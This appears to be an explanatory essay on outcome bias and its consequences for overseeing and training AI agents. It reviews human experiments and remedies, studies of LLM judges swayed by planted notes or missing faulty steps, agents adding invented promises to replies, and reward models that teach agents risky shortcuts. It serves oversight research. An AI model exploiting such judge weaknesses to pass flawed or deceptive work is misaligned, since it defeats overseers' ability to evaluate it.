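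If the overseer could read the agent's reasoning and trust it, the 30% would move close to 0% or 100%, and the result would matter less. If the agent might misreport its reasons, Baron and Hershey's remark about deceptive decision makers applies, and the overseer should rely more on results. But a single harmless deletion is weak evidence either way, because it would probably have happened even if the agent was guessing. Fifty deletions of unrelated folders, all harmless, would raise the 30% to about 85%.

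## What reduces outcome bias, and what fails to?

The most reliable way to prevent outcome bias is to collect the rating before the judge learns the outcome. Telling judges the odds, or showing them the same decision with both a good and a bad outcome, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Reminding judges to ignore the outcome isn't enough, and neither is choosing experts as judges. The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence for them.

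| Remedy | Evidence that it works | Needs several cases? | Needs a pause before the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the decision before learning the outcome | Strong: the effect vanished in two experiments with real money | No | Yes |
| State the odds the decision maker faced | Good: a quarter to a half of the effect disappeared | No | No |
| Show the same decision with both endings | Good: the effect shrank in three stories | Yes | No |
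| Draw attention to intentions before revealing outcomes | Limited: one experiment, with people comparing two cases | Yes, as tested | Yes |
| Think of what happened as events instead of choices | Limited: three experiments in one paper | No | No |
| Tell people to ignore the outcome | Weak: people who agree with the rule still break it | No | No |
| Use experts | Weak: several groups of professionals show the bias | No | No |
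| Make judges answer for their process | Indirect | No | No |

### Rating the decision first

A rating can't depend on an outcome that the judge doesn't know yet. In the Tilburg investment game, the outcome affected rewards only when principals learned it before choosing the reward.

A rating unaffected by the outcome can still be poor if it doesn't reflect the quality of the decision. Brownback and Kuhn's dice game provides only marginally reliable evidence that early ratings reflect it better. The pause before seeing the outcome also has to be compulsory, because most principals in that game looked at the roll when they could. Handing the decision to third parties with nothing to lose didn't remove the bias either.

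Many reviewers can't avoid eventually learning the outcome. A hospital committee, for example, may rate a decision first and then learn that the patient died. The early rating may survive, since many students in Baron and Hershey's 1988 experiments repeated their earlier rating when they met the same case with a different ending. That habit made the bias harder to measure, but it could be useful to a committee.

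It could also do harm, because someone who sticks to an earlier rating only to look consistent will do so even when the outcome is fair evidence, for example when the patient's death reveals something the notes left out. Also, the students compared two versions of a written case, which isn't quite the same as rating one decision, learning its outcome and rating it again.

### Instructions and odds

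Baron and Hershey reminded people to rate the thinking behind each decision, but the outcome still affected the ratings. Even people who said that outcomes shouldn't count favoured the successful decision, both in 1988 and in the 2023 replication. They already held the view that an instruction is meant to teach, so an instruction alone probably won't do much for anyone else. None of these experiments compared people who received the reminder with people who didn't, so it's harder to say how much the reminder helps.

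Facts seem to reduce outcome bias more than reminders do. When Kneer and Skoczeń added an expert's estimate of the risk to their stories, the outcome's effect shrank by between a quarter and a half, presumably because the estimate left less room for hindsight.

What remains can be large. In *Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome*, participants imagined living on a flood plain below a dam in Nebraska. In the first of two studies, releasing water early would certainly flood 400 homes. Holding it back would flood none if the weather stayed dry and 600 if heavy rain fell. If p is the chance of rain, holding the water is the better choice when

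600p < 400, so p must be below two thirds.

In the second study, an early release would flood 300 homes, which lowers the threshold to one half. The materials gave participants the chance of rain and the number of homes at risk, and said that the manager had the same information. Participants could have worked out whether he was right to hold the water, but the weather still strongly affected their judgments of him. Since everyone received the odds, the studies can't show how much worse the judgments would have been without them. Some participants may also have answered as angry residents, which is a natural way to play the part.

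Reviewers who ask what most people would have done in the decision maker's place can still be influenced by the outcome without noticing, although the question sounds more neutral. When Aiyer and colleagues asked their participants this question, the answers also differed depending on whether the operation had succeeded.

### Comparing a lucky case with an unlucky one

Kneer and Machery found smaller outcome effects when people judged, side by side, two characters who had done the same thing with different results. But five experiments in *Overcoming the outcome bias* (Sezer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) suggest that judges should not always compare cases.

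In one set of experiments, participants evaluated a person with fair intentions whose actions led to a bad result, a person with selfish intentions whose actions led to a good one, or both people together. In the first experiment, participants who saw both people gave more weight to outcomes than those who saw only one, although the researchers had expected them to pay more attention to intentions. In the next two, participants who evaluated one person at a time paid more attention to intentions, both when rewarding or punishing the person and when judging how valuable future dealings with them would be. In another experiment, third parties allocated funds to investment managers, and outcomes swayed them more when they evaluated the managers jointly.

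The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from different kinds of pairs. Anyone who compares the two mothers in Kneer and Machery's bath story can see that they differ only in luck. In Sezer and colleagues' pairs, the person with better intentions gets the worse result, so the judge has to weigh intentions against results, and results are probably easier to compare.

Sezer and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluating two people jointly makes it harder to attend to information about intentions. In their last experiment, drawing people's attention to the intentions before revealing the outcomes helped those evaluating both people to overcome the bias. This remedy combined a prompt with a pause before the outcome, and it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the pause.

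Comparison helps with some other biases. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman (2016) had people evaluate candidates for their expected future performance, either jointly or separately. Those who evaluated candidates jointly focused more on individual performance and less on group stereotypes than those who evaluated them separately. In both papers, comparison seems to draw attention to how well each person did. This is better than relying on a stereotype, but it is a problem when luck decided who did well.

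Two attempts by an AI agent at the same task resemble Sezer and colleagues' pairs more than the two mothers, because the attempts usually differ in their steps as well as their outcomes. If a careful attempt fails and a careless one succeeds, comparing them may lead an evaluator to give the result more weight than judging each one separately would.

### The papers that Francesca Gino co-authored

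Francesca Gino, one of the four researchers on *Overcoming the outcome bias*, is a former Harvard Business School professor whose other work is in dispute. In 2023 the research blog Data Colada presented evidence of data tampering in four papers she had co-authored. Harvard placed her on leave that June after an 18-month investigation and requested the retraction of four articles, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report the sources of the data in their joint papers. The journals have since retracted all four. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after an internal investigation found manipulated data in at least four studies, according to The Daily Beast's *Harvard Fires Star Business Professor for Faking Her Findings on Honesty*. Gino denies manipulating or falsifying data.

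Gino sued Harvard in 2023. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims before him (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). He emphasised that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct. Gino has asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract, and Harvard is pursuing a counterclaim that she gave it a falsified dataset in her defence.

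The papers at issue appeared in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, according to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026). Gino's two journal articles on outcome bias date from 2010 and 2016, so neither is among them. But the 2010 article has other problems.

That article, *Nameless Plus Harmless = Blameless*, by Gino, Lisa Shu and Max Bazerman, reported that outcomes influenced by chance affected how ethical people rated a decision, especially when they could identify the victim. Bazerman says on Many Co-Authors that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he never had the raw data. He later helped to repeat one of them. In *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)*, Li, Moore and colleagues (2025) report that their key preregistered analysis did not confirm the original result. Bazerman has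 written that he no longer stands by the paper's claims.

A failed replication doesn't prove tampering, and it is only weak evidence against outcome bias in general. Ratings of how ethical a decision was are close to ratings of wrongness, and other researchers' experiments found that outcomes affect ratings of wrongness less than they affect judgments about punishment. Still, nobody should rely on the 2010 article. The same caution applies to *No Harm, No Foul*, a working paper that Gino also co-authored, in which participants in two studies considered ethically questionable behaviour along with its outcome.

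The data in the 2016 article are less in doubt. Sezer, Zhang and Bazerman all state on Many Co-Authors that Gino was not involved in collecting data for any of its five experiments, and Zhang adds that only she and Sezer had access to the surveys and data files. The site doesn't vet these answers, and even an accurate account of who handled the data wouldn't show that the results replicate. But there is no specific reason to distrust them. The first experiment also contradicted the researchers' own prediction, which is mildly reassuring because people who invent data usually invent the result they hoped for.

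Gino had no part in most of the research on outcome bias, including the 1988 experiments, the 2023 replication, and the dice and investment games. The evidence for rating first, stating the odds, or showing one decision with both endings doesn't involve her either. The 2016 article is the main support for the claims that comparing mismatched cases makes the bias worse and that drawing attention to intentions beforehand helps.

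### Events instead of choices

Savani and King (2015), in *Perceiving outcomes as determined by external forces*, start from the idea that people show outcome bias because they underestimate how much outside forces determine results. If so, making those forces easier to notice should reduce the bias.

In the first of three experiments, people who thought of a person's interactions with the environment as events showed less outcome bias in a medical case than people who thought of them as actions or choices. In the other two, one about risky decisions and one about ethics, participants who first recalled past events showed less bias than those who recalled past actions or choices. The recalled events were unrelated to the decisions being judged, so the method seems to work by changing a general frame of mind.

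One risk is that a judge who sees everything as something that merely happened may give less credit and blame to everyone, including people who deserve it. That would shrink the gap in ratings between good and bad decisions as well as between lucky and unlucky ones. A convincing test would vary the quality of the decision as well as its outcome, as the dam studies did, and check that judges still rate bad decisions lower.

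The idea also can't fully explain the bias. In the dice game, everybody knew that a die roll would decide the result once the agent had bought his numbers, but principals still punished him for bad rolls.

### Judges, physicians and auditors

Knowing the outcome can bias experts too. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* describes an experiment with 84 German judges, recruited at training courses, who read a case either with or without its outcome. They rated how foreseeable the outcome was and whether the person involved had been negligent. Knowing the outcome biased their judgments, although deciding what somebody could have foreseen is part of a judge's job.

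The anaesthetists who reviewed malpractice claims were also judging their own field, and the injury swayed them far more than it swayed the community physicians who judged referrals. If the physicians' firmer views explain the difference, expertise may work like the expert's estimate in the flood story. But these studies didn't give the same case to experts and beginners, so they show that some experts are biased, but not whether experts are less biased than beginners. They also don't show whether seniority reduces the bias.

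Accountants have studied how supervisors rate their own staff, in ratings that affect careers. Auditors are supposed to exercise professional skepticism, which means questioning figures and explanations that don't look right. Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, found that evaluators rewarded staff whose skepticism uncovered a misstatement but penalised staff whose equally appropriate skepticism uncovered nothing.

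A little arithmetic shows why this is a problem. Suppose that following up an odd figure reveals a misstatement one time in ten, and that a supervisor adds 2 points to a staff member's rating when it does and takes off 1 point when it doesn't. The expected effect on the rating is

0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7

On these numbers, following up raises a staff member's expected rating only if the chance of finding a misstatement is above one in three. If the chance is one in ten, a staff member who cares about the rating would do better not to follow up, even if finding one misstatement in ten follow-ups is well worth the hours to the firm.

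Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the study and got the same pattern of rewards and penalties. They also tried to reduce the effect but failed (the paper is subtitled "A Replication and a Failed Attempt at Mitigation"). Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so the replication is not fully independent.

In their 2013 accounting review, Mertins and colleagues call for more research on how to mitigate the bias effectively. They also separate cognitive causes from motivational ones, a distinction that matters for choosing a remedy. Stating the odds may help a supervisor who honestly misjudges them, but it won't help one who has overrun the budget and wants somebody to blame.

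### Answering for the process

Organisations could also ask judges to explain how they reached a verdict (process accountability) instead of holding them to whether it proved right (outcome accountability). Research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others suggests that people often think more carefully when they have to justify their process. Much of that work concerns people making their own predictions and choices, though, so it may not apply to people who rate someone else's finished decision.

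Explaining a verdict is probably not enough to prevent outcome bias. In both the bypass replication and the 1988 card experiment, few people mentioned the outcome when they explained their answers, although it had affected those answers. A reviewer who knows that a patient died can write a sincere explanation that mentions only the risks of surgery, and anyone who checks it will find nothing wrong with the reasoning.

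Process accountability might still help with the motivational causes. A supervisor whose own superiors look only at results has a reason to judge the staff by results too. That reason would be weaker if the superiors instead asked whether the supervisor had rated the staff's decisions on what the staff knew at the time. But the superiors would also have to keep the outcome from biasing their own judgment.

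## Do people and AI judges show the bias when they rate AI decisions?

People seem to hold bad results against machines more than against other people, but a brief search of recent papers found no experiment in which people rated identical AI agent runs that ended differently by chance. Researchers have tested language models more directly, and some models change their judgments when they know how a case ended. In one experiment, several models responded to failures caused by chance by giving themselves bad advice for their next decision.

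### People judging machines

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 5,904 people in the United States responded to short stories. Participants were randomly assigned to read about either a machine or a human doing exactly the same thing. Between 150 and 200 people read each version and judged, among other things, how harmful, intentional and wrong the action was.

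Hidalgo and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the answers from dozens of stories. As Hidalgo explains in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, the wrongness of a human's action depended on harm multiplied by intention, while the wrongness of a machine's action depended almost entirely on harm. In simplified form:

wrongness (human) ≈ a × harm × intention

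wrongness (machine) ≈ b × harm

Suppose harm and intention run from 0 to 1, and the score is a × harm × intention for a human and b × harm for a machine, with a = 1 and b = 0.6 (invented values). An accident with harm of 0.8 and intention of 0.1 scores 0.08 for a human and 0.48 for a machine. If intention is 0.9 instead, the human scores 0.72 and the machine still scores 0.48. This matches the pattern the book reports, in which people forgave humans more readily for accidents and machines more readily when harm and intention were both high.

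Hidalgo and colleagues sum this up by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. That sounds like outcome bias, but "outcome" here means how harmful a participant thought the event was. Harm that the decision maker could foresee belongs in a rating of decision quality. In an earlier experiment that the book describes, a repairman or a repair robot in a mine can divert a runaway train from four miners towards one. People blamed the repairman for diverting the train and the robot for not diverting it. Everyone knew the consequences of each choice in advance, so luck played no part. People wanted the robot to care more about consequences, which isn't a bias in the sense used here. (When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight difference in the same direction, and it wasn't statistically reliable.)

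Their tsunami story is a closer test. An official or a machine tries to evacuate a whole town, and some participants read that the evacuation succeeded while others read that it failed (Hidalgo, *Trusting machines versus humans*). After a failure, people judged the machine harshly but still judged the human positively. The book says more generally that people are unforgiving of AI systems that take risks and fail.

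Harsher ratings after a failure don't by themselves show that people weigh outcomes more heavily for machines. For that, the gap between success and failure has to be larger for the machine:

[R(machine, success) − R(machine, failure)] > [R(human, success) − R(human, failure)]

If people also rated the machine lower after a success, they might just dislike leaving such decisions to machines. The statistical model is evidence against that explanation, because the extra wrongness people assigned to a machine's action varied with harm, and dislike alone would add the same amount at every level. But the model compares different stories, and the same people rated both harm and wrongness. Someone who condemned a machine may have rated the event as more harmful to be consistent.

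People may also have good reason to react more strongly to a machine's failure than to a person's. A person's mistake may be a one-off, but a flaw in a program will affect every copy of it, so people could learn more about future behaviour from a machine's failure. That is a reason to trust the machine less, but it doesn't make the original decision worse if everyone already knew the odds.

Results don't always affect people's judgments of machines more than their judgments of humans. In stories about hiring and promotion, participants gave humans more credit than machines for correcting a biased decision and more blame for making one. The stories are several years old, and none resembles reading through an AI agent's work step by step.

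### What is missing from the human evidence

Experiments with real interactions are harder to interpret. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), an AI manager either chose the participant as the best player or didn't, and the participant then rated the manager. The managers varied in how competent they seemed and which gender their faces suggested. Participants who were chosen gave better ratings to competent managers with feminine faces. Competence and gender made almost no difference to the ratings from participants who weren't chosen. The bad result may have led them to disregard what they knew about the manager, but they had also just lost something, like the principals in Brownback and Kuhn's dice game who punished an agent after a bad roll.

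Players in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) tended to keep their strategy after a game that ended with at least one point, and many changed it after a game that ended with none. Those who already played cautiously mostly kept their strategy in both cases. The researchers didn't assign the scores at random, so a bad score may have been a good reason to change.

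Filling the gap would take an experiment much like the bypass study. Two groups of raters would see the same trajectory with different endings, and the endings would differ only by chance. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have done little empirical work on cognitive biases of any kind in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

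Their own experiment tested a different bias. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban, and could check an AI system's answers online. They became more confident in the system's answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. An overseer who already expects an agent to be right might examine a run with a good result even less carefully. The experiment did not test this, because nobody in it rated a decision after learning how it turned out.

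### Language models that know the ending

The literature review in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) includes two studies of hindsight in language models. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a hindsight experiment about legal responsibility with language models and found much larger effects than in people. Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found that models' judgments about medical cases shifted when the models were given the patient's complete timeline, including what happened later. Neither study involved judging an AI agent's run. Models have also changed a great deal since 2024, so the size of the first effect may be out of date.

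Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied a task closer to an overseer's job. Language models judged whether an agent had completed its task. They received the agent's full trajectory and could inspect the results themselves, for example by running code or querying a database. Each judge's first verdict was the majority of three attempts. The judge then assessed the same run again after reading a one-sentence note claiming that an expert had already reached the opposite conclusion.

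The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but failed the run because the note said the agent had left requirements unmet. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the run reversed about one in ten correct verdicts.

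Notes claiming failure did more damage than notes claiming success in four of the five sets of tasks. The exception was a set of programming tasks in which the agent's record included passing tests, which may have made a false claim of failure harder to believe. In about 67% and 75% of the harmful reversals by two Claude models, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the expert. These two judges were also more likely to change a correct verdict after longer investigations.

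Brown and colleagues call this confirmation bias, and it differs from outcome bias in two ways. The note was a claim about the result, whereas an overseer who reads a finished run usually sees the result itself. The judges were also asked whether the task was done, and the outcome is relevant to that question. Still, the judges often followed the note even though they had better evidence. A judge that knows a run ended badly might similarly discount steps it would otherwise have approved, but the experiment didn't test this.

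### Judges that see only the reply

The simplest form of outcome feedback is to read only the end of a run. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured what this misses in a simulated customer-support desk. The agent is supposed to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount (or pass the case to a person), and reply. Like a real payment system, the software will pay a refund even if nobody has checked eligibility. An agent can therefore skip the check and still refund the right amount, much like the agent that deletes a folder without a backup and happens to cause no harm.

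The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 faulty ones. A program made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run, with 50 examples of each of six kinds of fault. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter language model, received only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. A second judge used the same model but received every step, with instructions to check each one.

| Runs | Reply-only judge flagged | Step-checking judge flagged |
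|---|---|---|
| Correct (100) | 33% | 0% |
| Faulty, but with the right refund or escalation (175) | 45% | 77% |
| Faulty, with the wrong result (125) | 84% | 98% |

The reply-only judge flagged almost half of the faults that did no damage, but that figure overstates how well it detects them. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge couldn't have told the two runs apart. It flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, and flagged the matching correct runs just as often.

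Mohammadi's measure of real detection subtracts these false alarms:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

For the four kinds of fault that didn't change the reply, detection was 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the step-checking judge. Across all six kinds, it was 0.16 and 0.83 respectively. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test in October with newer software, the judge flagged only 20% to 26% of runs with those four kinds of fault. Its detection was still 0, so the earlier, higher flag rates reflected only how readily the judge flagged runs in general.

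The results for the step-checking judge also contain a small test of outcome bias. Of the 50 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check, 25 ended with the right refund and 25 with too large a refund. The judge flagged all 50, so it didn't excuse the shortcut when the result was good. The test is limited because the judge only had to say whether there was a fault. If asked for a score, it might still have rated the runs with the right refund higher.

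A judge's ratings also depend on what it is asked to do with the steps. Mohammadi also showed the model every step but asked it only whether the reply was acceptable. It still flagged every refund paid without the check or for the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy.

Neither judge reliably checked the reply against the record. In 50 runs, the agent did everything correctly and then added an invented promise to its reply, such as a claim that it had also cancelled a subscription. The step-checking judge caught one wording, about a voucher, all 8 times it appeared, but it caught the other three wordings only once in 42 runs.

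The advantage of reading the steps was less clear when a model, instead of the script, did the work. Mohammadi had the same 14-billion-parameter model handle 60 cases. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of them, all because the agent stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these 13, but also 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and only 4 of the 47. The reply often shows that an agent stopped early, which gave the reply-only judge some evidence. The checker can't detect every kind of fault, and the sample is small, but the comparison suggests that neither judge is better for every kind of mistake.

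### Right answers from bad reasoning

A judge that reads the reasoning may still overlook a mistake in it if the final answer is right. CALM, a 2025 collection of tests for judge biases, calls this fallacy oversight. For example, a judge may accept an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits. The conclusion is correct, but the rule fails for other numbers. This resembles outcome bias, because a lucky result makes a poor method look good.

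Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test on 15 judges. Seven were ordinary language models, and eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. The judges compared pairs of answers to 500 mathematics and science questions, and both answers in each pair reached the right result. The researchers then broke the reasoning of the better answer without changing its result, so a good judge should have switched to the other answer.

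The typed decision models mostly penalized damaged reasoning. Their probability of preferring the damaged answer fell by a median of 0.83, close to a complete reversal. This suggests that these models, at least, do not generally ignore reasoning once the answer is right. However, they could compare the damaged answer with a sound one, which makes a mistake easier to see than when an overseer rates a single run.

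Older findings about AI judges may not apply to newer models. In the same study, the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, which shouldn't affect the verdict. Two language models from 2024 changed 37 and 21 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, while the five models from 2026 each changed at most 6 more. However, some of the other biases that Lukassen and colleagues tested had not become weaker.

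### Agents that learn from their own luck

Some agents write notes to themselves after a run and read them before the next one. ReasoningBank, a system published in 2025, uses different instructions for writing notes after successes and failures. After a failure, the model must work out why the run failed and how to prevent that next time. If the failure was just bad luck, the model still has to write something, even though there is no mistake in the agent's decision to explain.

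Nakayashiki tested what happens to the next decision. The study used 256 invented situations, each with a routine task, such as sending invoices, and two tools that could do it. A log covered each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, in which the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

In a sample case, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs (84.2%) and the worse one in 145 of 240 (60.4%). If the better tool then fails once more, its record drops to 202 of 241 (83.8%), and it is still clearly the better choice.

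A scripted agent used one of the tools, and the run either succeeded or failed with a temporary error. One of 11 language models then wrote a lesson from the run, using slightly modified ReasoningBank instructions. In a new session, the same model saw the log, the result of the last run and one saved note, and chose a tool for the next run. The note was either the lesson or one of several alternatives, including an irrelevant fact about the task.

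When the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases. With the irrelevant note they did so in 0.4%, and with a lesson written from a successful run also in 0.4%. To separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of simply hearing about the failure, Nakayashiki compared how much the result changed the choice with and without the lesson:

(11.6% − 0.1%) − (0.4% − 0.1%) = 11.2 percentage points

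Both 0.1% figures are the rates after the better tool had succeeded. Although the models had the full log and the lesson added no new observations about the tools, the lesson sometimes outweighed the log.

Part of this effect may be reasonable caution. In half of the situations, failures were independent one-off events according to the log, so a failure was no evidence about the next run. There the effect was 4.2 points, which is clearly a mistake. In the other half, the log didn't include this information, and the effect was 18.1 points. A model in that half could reasonably suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken, although the lesson gave it no extra evidence for that.

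Good luck had almost no effect. When the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose that tool again in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.3% for models that read the irrelevant note. Good and bad luck may have had different effects because the instructions for failures imply that something went wrong, but Nakayashiki didn't test this explanation. The result is only mildly reassuring about careless agents that get lucky, because these models had a log showing that the tool was unreliable, whereas an agent that deletes an unfamiliar folder usually has no record of how such deletions turn out.

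The 11 models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in the comparison above. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points. The other six showed larger effects, and the table gives the percentage of cases in which each chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance, along with the average for all 11 models.

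| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson with a reminder to judge the decision | Lesson from a single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 4.3 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
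| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

The last two columns show the remedies. The first remedy added three sentences to the instructions for writing the lesson. They instructed the model to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat one outcome as evidence either way, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. This is close to the reminder that Baron and Hershey gave their students, but Nakayashiki could compare models that received it with models that didn't. On average, it removed about a third of the wrong choices. It removed all of them for Gemini 3.8 Flash and none for Mistral Large 4.

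The second remedy used the same instruction after successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The average fell to 3.1%, although Mistral Large 4 again barely improved. This remedy made two changes at once, so the study can't show which helped.

In three of the examples that Nakayashiki prints, the lesson sensibly advised switching to the other tool if an error occurred during a run, but the model applied the advice to its first choice in the next run, before anything had gone wrong. Nakayashiki didn't measure how often this happened. The lessons also influenced Kimi K3 and Grok 4.7, which almost never obeyed a saved note that simply told them to use the worse tool. A test that only plants bad orders in an agent's memory would have missed the problem in both models.

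Nakayashiki registered the analysis before collecting the data and published the records, so the study is easier to check than most. But it is a preprint by a single author, who used AI models for most of the design, programming and drafting, and no outside researcher had reviewed it. Each model chose between two tools once, after reading one note, and never ran the tool. Agents that collect hundreds of notes could increase the error, or correct it as more results come in.

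Nakayashiki also tested the remedies only on failures that really were bad luck. When a tool has actually broken, an agent should stop using it after seeing it fail, but a model that has learned to excuse single failures might take longer to notice the problem.

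## What happens when outcome-biased ratings are used to train an AI agent?

The harm depends on how the training algorithm uses the ratings. If it averages many ratings of the same decision, good and bad luck cancel out and the bias may hardly matter. If it compares single runs, uses a rating scale with few points or keeps only the best runs, it can teach an agent to gamble. Most of the evidence is mathematical or comes from games and simulations, where agents learned from actual scores rather than from biased people's ratings.

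### When luck averages out

Suppose an overseer's rating is the quality of the decision plus a positive constant c times the outcome. Write q(a) for the quality of an action a, measured as the outcome it produces on average. Then

rating = q(a) + c × outcome

average rating = q(a) + c × q(a) = (1 + c) × q(a)

Any single rating may be far from the action's quality. But each action's average rating is its quality multiplied by the same number, so the best action still has the highest average, however large c is.

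Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the rewards its actions earn, and with enough attempts it works on averages like these. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested imperfect rewards in a setting where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They degraded the program that supplied the training reward in seven ways, for example by letting it check only the outcome or by replacing it with an LLM judge, and trained agents on each version. They report that random errors weakened what the agents learned without reversing it, and that systematic errors were harmless if they left the ranking of behaviours unchanged.

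Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, reaches a similar result for a common method of training language models. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm rewards each attempt according to how far its score is above or below the average for all the attempts. If a faulty grader marks 10% of successes as failures, the expected change to the agent is 90% as large as it should be, but in the same direction.

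The averaging argument fails if the outcome leaves out part of what makes a decision good. Suppose a careful agent has a decision quality of 1.0 and an average outcome of 0.6. A second agent reads private files it doesn't need, which lowers its decision quality to 0.7 but raises its average outcome to 0.9. If c is above 1, the second agent gets the higher average rating.

Averaging also needs many attempts at the same decision. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that some methods estimate the chance of success by running many attempts from each situation, which is impractical for a robot that can't be reset at will. A software agent in a test environment is easier to restart. An agent working in a company may meet each situation only once, although a model that generalises well can still learn from similar ones.

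### Comparing single runs

The folder example shows what can go wrong without averages. The numbers are an illustration, not data. Deleting the folder without a backup earns +1 nine times in ten, when it is junk, and −20 one time in ten, when it isn't. Copying the folder first takes longer and always earns +0.5. Deleting it earns, on average,

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

so copying is clearly the better decision. Someone who recorded the true payoffs would usually find this out fairly soon. There is a 35% chance of seeing no disaster in ten deletions, but only a 1.5% chance in forty.

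Now suppose that an overseer sees one run of each kind and picks the one that ended better. The deletion wins 90% of the time. Developers often turn comparisons like these into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

P(deleting beats copying) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_delete − s_copy))

If deleting wins 90% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference is

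s_delete − s_copy = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

A reward model that scores the two actions this way rates the worse one much higher, and an agent trained to raise its score will delete folders without copying them. Collecting more comparisons only makes the estimate of 2.2 more precise. The size of the loss makes no difference either, because the action would lose the same comparisons whether the loss was 20 or 20,000.

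Real overseers don't look only at results. Suppose they judge by the result in a share b of comparisons and correctly choose copying in the rest. Deleting then wins 0.9b of the time, which is more than half only if b is above 56%. That is a strong bias. But if the overseers can't tell which decision was better and guess in the remaining comparisons, deleting wins

0.9b + 0.5(1 − b) = 0.5 + 0.4b

of the time, so even a slight bias puts the wrong action ahead. Outcome bias is therefore most dangerous where overseers find the work hard to judge.

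A reward model that reads the whole run, including the ending, could score a harmless deletion and a disastrous one separately, but it would also need to learn how much worse the disaster is. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that comparisons of results can't always reveal this. In their example, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, so the agent should take it, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so it shouldn't. In both cases, someone who always prefers the better result ranks winning first, the safe option second and losing last, so even infinitely many comparisons can't show whether the agent should gamble.

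In theory, a reward model can learn how much better one result is than another from how often people mistakenly prefer the worse one. The usual model assumes that these mistakes become rarer as the gap between the results grows. If the scores in the folder example are used as rewards, an overseer would prefer a disaster to a safe copy about once in 800 million comparisons (1 / (1 + e^20.5)). No dataset is large enough to measure that rate, so in practice a reward model can learn that the disaster is worse, but not that it is 20 times as bad as a success is good.

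### Do people compare results or decisions?

So far the overseers have mostly compared results. Researchers who study how to train agents on human comparisons distinguish two ways of comparing runs. In the partial-return model, people prefer the run that collected more reward. In the regret model, they prefer the run whose actions fell less far short of the best available ones. The regret of an action is

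regret = value of the best available action − value of the action taken

Values here are averages over the possible outcomes, so luck doesn't affect them. Deleting the folder has a regret of 0.5 − (−1.1) = 1.6 whatever the folder contained. In the regret model, people would prefer copying in about 83% of comparisons (1 / (1 + e^−1.6)), and the Bradley-Terry score for copying would be 1.6 higher than the score for deleting.

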